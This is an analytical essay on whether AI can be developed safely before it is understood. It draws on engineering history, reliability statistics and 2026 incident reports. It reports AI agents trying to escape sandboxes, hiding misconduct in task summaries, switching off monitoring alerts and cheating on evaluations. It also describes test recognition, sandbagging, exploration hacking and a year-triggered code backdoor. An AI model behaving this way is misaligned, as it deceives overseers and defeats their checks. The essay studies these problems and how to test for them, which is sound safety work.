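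That event exposed another weakness, which OpenAI also corrected. Its new shutdown system, Control Room, can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, even if the program running the model does not carry out the instruction. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, adds that if Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop working until it is restored. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Within three months, OpenAI had gone from missing an attack to detecting a breach in minutes, and then to being able to stop one in seconds. Supporters of the iterative view can fairly cite this as the kind of learning they predict.

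Mowshowitz argues that when OpenAI took its internal model offline earlier in the year, it added safeguards and trained the model to remember its instructions better, but did not address why the model kept trying to escape. The Hugging Face attack followed. He cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%. The rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were similarly high. In at least half of its attempts to cheat, Sol had noticed the rule it was breaking. OpenAI could therefore have seen the problem in at least two earlier models, but had not removed it from Sol.

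Mowshowitz thinks that iterative development can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who only patches each case is sitting on "a time bomb". The cases that OpenAI published in September may include an example. On 9 July it found that models had been putting instructions into their own summaries of a task to hide mistakes or misconduct. On 9 August it found an unreleased research model inserting unrelated instructions into its summaries, 27 of them in all. Finding the July failure did not prevent a similar one a month later, although the two may have had different causes, and the second model may have finished much of its training before anyone knew about the first failure.

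It is harder to say whether the models were getting worse. OpenAI warned that its reports describe individual cases and do not show how common such behaviour is. A company that monitors more activity will also find more of it. Stronger models receive longer tasks with more access, so they have more chances to do something wrong. Misconduct could be getting rarer per task while incidents become more frequent and more serious.

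A failure in October involved the safeguards themselves. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI's agents, while doing two internal coding tasks, had weakened a system that watches models for misconduct and switched off some of its alerts. OpenAI was still investigating whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid being monitored, and said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The agents had interfered with monitoring, which had improved more than anything else since July. The company had caught the problem, but without knowing why the agents had done this, it could not be confident about what the next model would do.

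By November OpenAI had built this doubt into its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on the 18th, says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and security during training. OpenAI had learned from Hugging Face not to trust sandboxes alone, and it now uses several layers of protection in case one fails. It has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research systems, and it requires a safety review before staff can use a research model and another before release. OpenAI says that these requirements slow its releases. In a policy statement in September, it had called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. These measures partly meet Mowshowitz's condition, but they do not specify what evidence would make the company stop for good.

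The reviews also begin much earlier than the term "iterative deployment" suggests. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, the September breach happened during training, and the agents that switched off alerts were doing internal work. A gradual public release could not have revealed these problems while the stakes were low, because they arose before the public had access to the models or in work that the public never saw. The companies learned about them by building and running the models, and the first people harmed in July were outsiders who had not agreed to take part in the test.

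## What do other technologies show about building before understanding?

Engineers have long learned from their own failures, and AI companies that do the same can point to that history. Machine learning researchers argued about it in December 2017 at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had won an award for an older paper, and Rahimi used the acceptance speech to compare machine learning to alchemy. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) explains that he meant the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well in practice but were very poorly understood.

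Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Ali Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that useful inventions have almost always come before their theory, and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. He explained that theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He also thought that demanding theory first had already done harm. Researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed, even though the networks often worked.

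The two sides were closer than this sounds. Rahimi and Recht (2017) wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that they had used "alchemy" to mean a method that gets practical results, not as an insult. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that people could explain to one another why their methods worked. He didn't think the problem was a shortage of theory. LeCun also wanted better understanding, but he didn't think its absence was a reason to give up a method that worked.

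LeCun's examples only partly hold up. The steam engine is the best of them. Thomas Newcomen built a working one in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of such engines in 1824. Spectacles were in use centuries before anyone could explain them properly, but within three years of the first telescopes, Johannes Kepler had described how they form an image. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a full theory of lift, but they had first measured the lift of some 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel. Radio is a weaker example. Claude Shannon's theory of information came later, in 1948, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves in the 1860s, before anyone had produced them. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer on paper in 1936, before engineers built electronic ones. The atomic bomb, which LeCun does not mention, also began as theory. Leo Szilard had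 the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first explosion (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

So people often built technologies before they understood them, but not always. We also can't infer from the order how much harm people suffered while learning, which matters more for a decision about superintelligence.

### Boilers, a bridge and an airliner

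Early steam engines ran at low pressure. Around 1800, engineers began to use high pressure, which made engines small enough for boats and locomotives, and boilers began to burst. In 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents reported that about 230 explosions on American steamboats since 1816 had killed more than 2,500 people.

People disagreed about why steam boilers exploded. One popular theory was that an overheated boiler split water into explosive hydrogen. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, with federal money, ran experiments on a small boiler with glass windows. Its researchers found no support for the hydrogen theory, showed that an ordinary build-up of pressure could burst a boiler, and measured how iron weakens as it gets hot. In 1852 Congress required inspectors to test the boilers of passenger steamboats and to license the engineers who ran them.

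Boilers kept exploding after physicists worked out thermodynamics around 1850. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and American engineers published a common boiler code only in 1915. The theory explained how much work an engine could get out of heat, but preventing explosions took knowledge of metals, safety valves and inspection, most of which came from accidents and experiments. This supports LeCun's point about order. It also suggests that a theory of how AI systems learn could be correct and still leave out what developers need to know to prevent a disaster.

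The Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State failed although its designers had a good theory. It opened in July 1940 with the third-longest span in the world and an unusually thin, narrow deck. The theory behind this design showed that the weight of a long suspension bridge helps to hold it steady, but it treated wind as a constant sideways push. The deck moved a lot in light winds, and on 7 November, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, it began to twist and then broke apart.

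The bridge could easily have withstood a steady push of that strength. But as the deck twisted, it changed the airflow around it, which pushed it further. Each twist took more energy from the wind than the structure could absorb. Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, was already studying the movement on a model and had proposed changes to the deck a few days before the collapse. Designers later began routinely testing models in wind tunnels, and the replacement, which opened in 1950, had a much deeper and stiffer deck. Wind had also destroyed several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but engineers had largely forgotten that lesson because the newer theory seemed to make it unnecessary.

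The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in Britain in 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its other Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to deal with every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people.

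Investigators then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of flight. The metal tore near the corner of an opening after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated stretching had produced tiny cracks that grew until the cabin burst. The manufacturer had tested for this weakness before the Comet entered service, and its test section had lasted for more than 15,000 simulated flights. But engineers had earlier put the same section under much higher pressure to check its strength, which made the metal around the openings more resistant to cracking, so the section lasted longer than an ordinary cabin would.

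Fixing everything except the real cause led to 21 more deaths. Mowshowitz sees the same danger when AI developers patch each failure without asking why it happened. Investigators were able to find the cause because the Royal Navy recovered much of the wreckage and an identical aircraft was available to test. Aircraft designers everywhere could then use the findings.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

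Doctors have often relied on treatments they could not explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not show how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have used lithium for bipolar disorder since the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers still disagree about how it works.

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used this history in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Many people want medical AI to explain its recommendations, even if that makes it less accurate. London argued that this may be a mistake in fields like medicine, where knowledge of causes is often incomplete and showing by careful tests that a method works can matter more than explaining it. A convincing explanation can also be false. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived a heart attack because the drugs suppressed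 irregular heartbeats, which can kill. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

This is a strong argument for tested reliability, but it applies only when the tests resemble actual use. Thalidomide, which a West German company began to sell as a sedative in 1957, seemed very safe for the adults who took it. Nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy, and it caused severe defects in about 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in 1961. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug because she found the evidence of safety inadequate. She could not have known the mechanism, which researchers began to work out only in 2010. Her decision fits London's view well, because she asked for better evidence, not an explanation.

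Researchers also design drug trials to keep mistakes small. They start with a few volunteers and stop if too many are harmed. London's argument therefore works well for an AI system that reads X-rays, since doctors can compare thousands of its answers with what they later find in the patients. But the argument includes no method for running an equivalent trial of a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

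### Would the bomb ignite the air?

In one well-known case, people feared that a first test could kill everyone and tried to calculate the risk in advance. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse the nuclei of its nitrogen atoms. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread around the world.

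J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, and they concluded that they would need experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe's calculations indicated that the first bomb would not get hot enough, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The United States tested the bomb in July 1945 without those measurements. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made them in the early 1950s, on an accelerator built for the purpose, and the younger scientists did not learn what the results were for.

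The surviving version of the full argument, report LA-602, dates from August 1946, a year after the test. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that it probably resembles the wartime reasoning, though he has found only references to an earlier report from 1943. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared two rates at each temperature T:

S(T) = energy lost as radiation / energy gained from fusion.

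If this "safety factor" stays above 1, the hot air loses heat faster than the reaction produces it, and the reaction dies out. Similarly, a twisting bridge deck is stable as long as it loses energy faster than the wind supplies it.

The three physicists understood the radiation loss well but not the fusion rate, so they took the worst case for fusion. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted almost every time they touched and that each reaction released as much energy as possible. Even so, S stayed above 1. It fell to about 1.6, but only at around 100 billion degrees, whereas Wiescher and Langanke say that a bomb heats the air to a few million. The Oak Ridge measurements later showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

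To assess this risk, the physicists needed only an upper limit on one quantity and a lower limit on another, not a complete theory of nuclear explosions. They still ended by noting "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and asking for further work. Restricted Data also quotes the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1946 that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. Compton reportedly had a limit in mind of about three chances in a million, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Some AI researchers now use the term "Compton constant" for a similar estimate.

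Ord credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked it. Secrecy prevented any outside review, and the people doing the calculation wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a second team could have analysed the problem independently and a "red team" could have looked for the best arguments against going ahead.

Ord also doubts that they could have been sure enough of their arithmetic, because a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 was far more powerful than predicted. The United States exploded the bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March that year. It produced 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that its scientists had predicted 6 to 7, while Ord gives the prediction as 5. On the usual account, the bomb's designers expected only the lithium-6 in the fuel to add to the explosion, but the lithium-7, which they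 had thought was inert, also contributed a great deal. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) says that exactly how they got the yield wrong is still classified.

Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test reached inhabited islands within hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation (Kunkle and Ristvet, *Castle Bravo*, 2013). The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September. Public anger over the test helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

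A small calculation shows why this matters for the earlier one. Suppose an argument says that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the risk would then be one in a thousand. The total risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. The figures are invented, but anyone who offers a theory as proof that a superintelligence is safe would face the same problem. LA-602 was less exposed to it than Castle Bravo, because its assumptions were deliberately pessimistic and the bomb's designers had been trying to predict the actual yield.

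### Biologists who stopped first

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. Researchers had just learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. The group worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus or genes for antibiotic resistance might escape and spread, though nobody had been harmed or knew how likely harm was.

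About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the general pause with graded rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed that some experiments should not go ahead for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976.

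The rules loosened as evidence arrived. When volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, it soon disappeared from their bodies. In a high-security laboratory, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA infected mice far less easily than the virus did. By the early 1980s the guidelines exempted most experiments.

Some biologists, drawing on experiments done after 1974, later thought the episode had been an overreaction. The harmless outcome does not show that the original worry was foolish, any more than it did for GPT-2. The pause was useful because researchers could learn something about the dangers of the experiments they had put off without running them, by testing a weakened strain or a mouse virus instead.

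In December 2024, 38 scientists made a more far-reaching request in the journal *Science*, asking that nobody create a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Many of the molecules in living things can have a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. The scientists argued that immune systems might fail to recognise it, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack or digest it, so it might spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. Some of them had worked towards making one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

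They thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. In 2025, researchers met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research to restrict. Many want to keep making individual mirror molecules, which could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Some object to restrictions on work that is still far from producing a living cell.

The call to halt work on mirror bacteria is the closest precedent for the understanding-first view. Scientists asked for a halt before anyone had built the dangerous organisms, based on what they knew about the parts, and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to build them. But this was a much easier request to make than a halt to AI development. Few people had money or careers at stake, and there was no existing product like the AI systems that companies already sell to millions of customers.

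### When failure could teach

When people learned by failing, four things were true. The damage was limited, even when it was terrible. Investigators could find out what had gone wrong. People had another chance to build the technology properly. And the technology did not behave differently because someone was testing it.

Engineers can usually assume that a product will behave the same way in use as it does in tests, but not always. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions while driving the cars, and in 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

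| Case | Limited damage | Causes open to study | Another attempt possible | Same behaviour when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes | Yes, slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Tacoma Narrows bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comet airliner | Yes | Yes, from wreckage | Yes | Mostly; one test strengthened the metal |
| Thalidomide | Yes | Effects quickly, mechanism much later | Yes | Yes, but no proper tests in pregnancy |
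| Volkswagen diesels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Castle Bravo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burning atmosphere (feared) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA (feared) | Unknown in 1974 | Yes, with safer substitutes | Probably | Mostly, though bacteria evolve |
| Mirror bacteria (feared) | Perhaps not | Partly, from their molecules | Perhaps not | Mostly, though bacteria evolve |
| AI systems in 2026 | So far | Partly | Yes | Not always |
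| Superintelligence | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Perhaps not |

The failures of present AI systems are more like the Comet's crashes than like the feared burning of the atmosphere. The failures in 2026 harmed other companies, but those companies recovered and developers built new safeguards. Developers have some advantages over the Comet's investigators, since they can record everything an agent does and run the same model again. They can still fail to find the cause, and in October OpenAI could not say why its agents had switched off alerts. Testing is already a problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that Anthropic was testing it.

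For superintelligence, much depends on whether the damage would be limited. If Yudkowsky is right, a failure would leave nobody to examine the cause or try again, so three of the four conditions would fail together. If Barak is right that well-armed defenders could contain a hostile system, all three might hold. History can't settle this, because no technology has killed everyone, and if one had, nobody would be left to study it. A reader of Restricted Data makes the related point that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

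The Volkswagen case shows how the problem with testing could make the other problems worse. Researchers caught the company by measuring its cars' emissions in ordinary use, which was safe because one more drive did little harm. But observing a superintelligence in ordinary use would already be Yudkowsky's critical try. Shlegeris's hope of studying such problems early still has some support, because AI systems have begun to recognise tests at a stage when their failures are survivable.

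If the damage might not be limited, the older cases offer two ways to proceed. Biologists put off the dangerous experiment and studied safer substitutes. That would work for AI to the extent that weaker systems resemble a superintelligence, which the two camps disagree about. The bomb's physicists calculated a limit with pessimistic assumptions, which they could do because energy is conserved and they knew how hot air loses it. Nobody has yet found a comparable quantity in an AI system, with a known value beyond which the system could not take control.

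## How much can testing show without understanding?

Without a known limit of that kind, developers have to judge an AI system mainly by watching what it does. Even when every test goes well, how much they can conclude depends on how many tests they ran and how closely those tests resembled real use. The effect of the number of tests is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI agent has a fixed chance p of ignoring an instruction to stop, and that each test is independent of the others. The chance that it stops correctly n times in a row is

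(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening, and reject anything higher with 95% confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

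By the rule of three, an agent that stopped in all of 3,000 simulated offices could still fail as often as one time in 1,000. Drug companies use the same rule to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

To show that an AI system fails no more than once in a million tasks, a company would need to run about 3 million tests without a failure. A large company could do that, but a popular system might carry out a billion tasks a day, and at one failure per million it would fail 1,000 times a day. Showing that it would fail less than once a year on average would take more than a trillion tests without a failure.

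For driverless cars, the amount of testing required becomes impractical much sooner. In the United States, about 1.09 people die in crashes per 100 million miles driven by people. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

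A fleet that kills nobody is the easiest case. If driverless cars caused deaths at the human rate, researchers who wanted to estimate that rate to within 20% would have to wait for about

(1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96

deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. That means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million clean miles would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Test driving can therefore settle questions about common failures, but the safer a car is, the longer it takes to measure how safe.

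RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to gauge the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many are on the road. This supports the iterative view, because public use supplies far more trials than any company could run. The public then bears the risk of those trials. That may be reasonable for a car that could kill a few people at a time, but public trials don't help with a failure that must not happen even once.

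### Software that must almost never fail

Aerospace engineers had worked on this problem much earlier. The system-safety specialist Peter Ladkin was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of two 1993 papers on the same difficulty in critical software (Ladkin 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies.

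The standard is this strict because people fly so much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a critical system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Engineers also repair the faults they find, and the iterative view relies on this. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to see how far repair could go. One program still failed on 98% of its inputs after programmers had removed one bug, but on fewer than one in a thousand after they had removed six. If that trend continued perfectly, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for the flight computer, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

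Testing and repair improve a program more slowly over time because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. The remaining faults are rarer, so they take longer to find, and fixing them prevents fewer failures. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run of the program.

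AI developers usually fix a model by retraining it, rather than by repairing one bug at a time. Retraining changes the model's behaviour in many situations at once, including ones the developers never tested. A single round might therefore remove thousands of rare failures that nobody had seen, or it might create some. Without a theory of generalisation, developers can't tell which, so they can't assume they will do better or worse than the programmers in these studies.

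Littlewood and Strigini also asked what to expect from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, if an engineer knows nothing else about it. They showed that the chance of its running for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Judged by testing alone, a program that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failing. For a 99% chance of one year without failure, an engineer would need 99 years of failure-free testing. Anyone who wants more confidence than this needs other evidence, such as a well-understood theory, a simple design or long experience with nearly identical products.

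Experience is what AI companies have most of. A company might argue that its methods produced safe models before and will do so again. With no other information, the chance that a method succeeds next time after n successes in n attempts is

(n + 1) / (n + 2),

which is about 91% after nine successes. Even this assumes that the next product belongs with the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and AI developers have no accepted measure of how similar a new model is to the last one in the respects that matter for safety.

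In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the basic message of their earlier paper still held. They said they had never set a fixed limit on what engineers can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much people know about similar systems. Cheaper computers had also made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, the main doubt was more likely to be whether the test set-up could be trusted.

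### Passing because it is a test

AI developers have a particular reason for that doubt, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model behaves well only when it is being tested, and a 90% chance that it is aligned and would pass every test honestly. The model then passes 500 tests. By Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, the chance that it is the bad kind of model is now

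0.1L / (0.1L + 0.9),

where L is the chance that a bad model would pass all 500 tests.

If a bad model recognises every test, L is 1 and the probability that the model is bad stays at 10%, however many more tests it passes. If each test independently has a 1% chance of exposing a bad model, L is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, and the probability falls to about 0.07%.

Much depends on the tests being independent. Suppose the developer thinks that a bad model is equally likely to recognise all the tests or to have that 1% chance of exposure on each one. L is then about 0.5, and 500 passes reduce the 10% only to 5.3%. More tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it further. The developer would learn more from a different kind of test that might catch a model able to recognise the first kind.

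The 10% in this example is invented, and there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a real figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when nothing has failed yet, analysts should state their starting beliefs openly and use all the information they have, because supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting advice. In this dispute, someone who agrees with Yudkowsky would start well above 10%, and someone who agrees with Barak might start well below it. If a test cannot distinguish between the two kinds of model, both people can accept the result and still disagree as much as before.

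Cotra's talk to AI safety researchers, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* (2023), described how a model might come to behave well only while people can retrain it. If a model's goal is to get high scores and it understands how people train it, being helpful usually serves it best while they can retrain it. Once they can't, seizing control of its own scoring might serve it better. Many other goals would give it the same reason to behave well until then.

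Cotra imagined researchers measuring how many examples a model needs before it stops flattering its users. A small model might need tens of thousands, a larger one 1,000, and an enormous one only three. Larger models might be naturally inclined to behave well, or they might be quicker to work out what their trainers want, and the results would look the same either way. She still wanted researchers to make such measurements, but warned that good results would be hard to interpret.

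In her view, the model cares most about how much control people have over it, so a convincing imitation of an office is not enough if the model knows people can still correct it.

### How often do models notice?

Cotra was mostly describing future models, but within a few years researchers could measure something like this in real ones. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, searched models' chains of thought for remarks about testing. During one training run, the share of alignment tests in which the model made such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%.

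The researchers altered models' reasoning to check whether recognising a test changed how they acted. The models took fewer covert actions, such as quietly breaking a rule, when made to reason that they were in a test, and more when made to reason that they were not. The study's main success was that training against covert actions cut their rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model mention testing more often, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

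Later system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, describe the same difficulty. According to Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo found no extreme misconduct, but the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

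These percentages, and the figure of about half for OpenAI's Astra, do not form a trend, because the tests and the ways of counting differed. Counting written remarks also misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so in writing, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario. A high rate of recognition makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, but it does not show that the model is hiding anything, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would elsewhere.

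### Why ability is easier to test than alignment

A capability test checks whether a model could do something if it tried, while an alignment test checks whether it would try. Hubinger trusts capability tests more because developers can train a model on the task before testing it, though how much this helps depends on the kind of training.

If testers only ask a model to do the task, it can fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Reinforcement learning makes sandbagging harder because it rewards success, but a model could avoid ever trying the approach that works, leaving the training nothing to reward. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking. The most reliable method is to train the model directly on examples of people doing the task well. Each example adjusts the model's parameters towards a good performance, whatever the model would have chosen to do. To resist, the model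 would have to predict how training was about to change it and arrange its thinking to prevent the change. Hubinger expects this to be too difficult for AI systems until they are well beyond human level, unless developers make it easier, for example by letting a model edit its own parameters.

This method requires people who can produce the examples, so it cannot measure abilities that no person has. It also has no equivalent for testing alignment. If developers train an agent to let staff switch it off and then test whether it does, the training has changed the behaviour they wanted to measure. A pass shows only that the agent can stop when told to, which was already clear.

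Hubinger sketched a rule based on this difference. If capability tests indicate that the next model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, a developer may train it. If the model might be able to, the developer needs good evidence from alignment tests that it won't try. Capability tests can therefore be the main evidence of safety only while models are too weak to be very dangerous. After that, Hubinger would also want to test how well developers understand the model.

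Even capability tests can prove only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one, an asymmetry that Grey and Segerie (2025) describe in *Safety by Measurement*. If testers fail to get a model to do something, someone else may succeed with better instructions or tools, and trivial changes in a question's wording can affect performance. Abilities that look harmless one at a time may also be dangerous together.

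Test results are also harder to interpret when a model cheats. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often exploited flaws in the tasks instead of doing them as intended. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted these runs as failures and more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long, when it counted them as successes. At the recent doubling time of about four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considered neither figure robust.

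More tasks of the same kind would not have narrowed the gap, because a run in which a model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Hubinger's remedy of training the model on the task could make things worse if the scoring still rewarded cheating. METR couldn't measure the model's ability cleanly because the model was not doing what the testers intended, which is an alignment problem.

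### How testers can do better

Defenders of testing can accept all this and reply that the 500 tests don't have to be identical. The Bayesian example supports them, since even a 1% chance of exposure on each test made a large difference. Current models are also far from recognising every test. If a bad model fails to recognise half the tests, and misbehaves in one in 50 of those, each test has a 1% chance of exposing it.

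Testers can raise that chance by making tests more varied and more like real use. They can build tests from records of real work, so that a model gets the same untidy files and half-finished conversations it would get from users. Grey and Segerie also recommend varying the tools and opportunities a model receives, from very few to everything it might have in use. Developers can also keep watching a model after release, as researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. However, the tests that a model fails to recognise as tests may be mostly those in which it has nothing to gain by misbehaving, and these would expose very little.

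Another approach is to test the safeguards, using what Grey and Segerie call control evaluations. Testers assume the model is hostile, have it try to get past the monitoring and the sandbox, and see whether it succeeds. They don't need to know the model's goals, only its capabilities, which are usually easier to determine. The result is only as good as the attack, though, and a hostile model could deliberately underperform. The method also becomes less useful as models find attacks that testers would never have thought of.

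Auditing games can show how good a set of tests is, because researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether the tests find it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting quirks in the AI systems that score models during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three of them found it. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its parameters or training data, did not find it.

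Experiments like this can provide an estimate of L, whose value in the Bayesian example was invented. If a set of tests catches 95 out of 100 deliberately flawed models, L is about 0.05, and passing the tests lowers a 10% probability that a model is flawed to about 0.6%. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and a model that learned to deceive over a long period of training may hide its deception better than one that researchers spent a few days training to deceive.

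Planted flaws can also show that a method does not work. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security weaknesses when told it was 2024, so a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained similar models against examples of their bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hid the flaw better.

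Evidence from inside a model helps because it doesn't depend on what the model reveals through its behaviour. Anthropic used such evidence to find that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was misleading. Suppose an internal check would catch 80% of the bad models that pass the behavioural tests. In the example where 500 passes left a 5.3% chance that the model was bad, a clean result would cut that chance to about 1.1%.

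That calculation assumes the 80% doesn't depend on how a bad model got through the earlier tests. Engineers once made a similar assumption about software. They had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs and could outvote one another's mistakes. This helped, but Littlewood and Strigini report that it helped much less than independent failures would have, partly because inputs that were hard for one team tended to be hard for the others. Checks on AI models may also fail together, since a model good enough to fool the behavioural tests may also have internal activity that is unusually hard to read.

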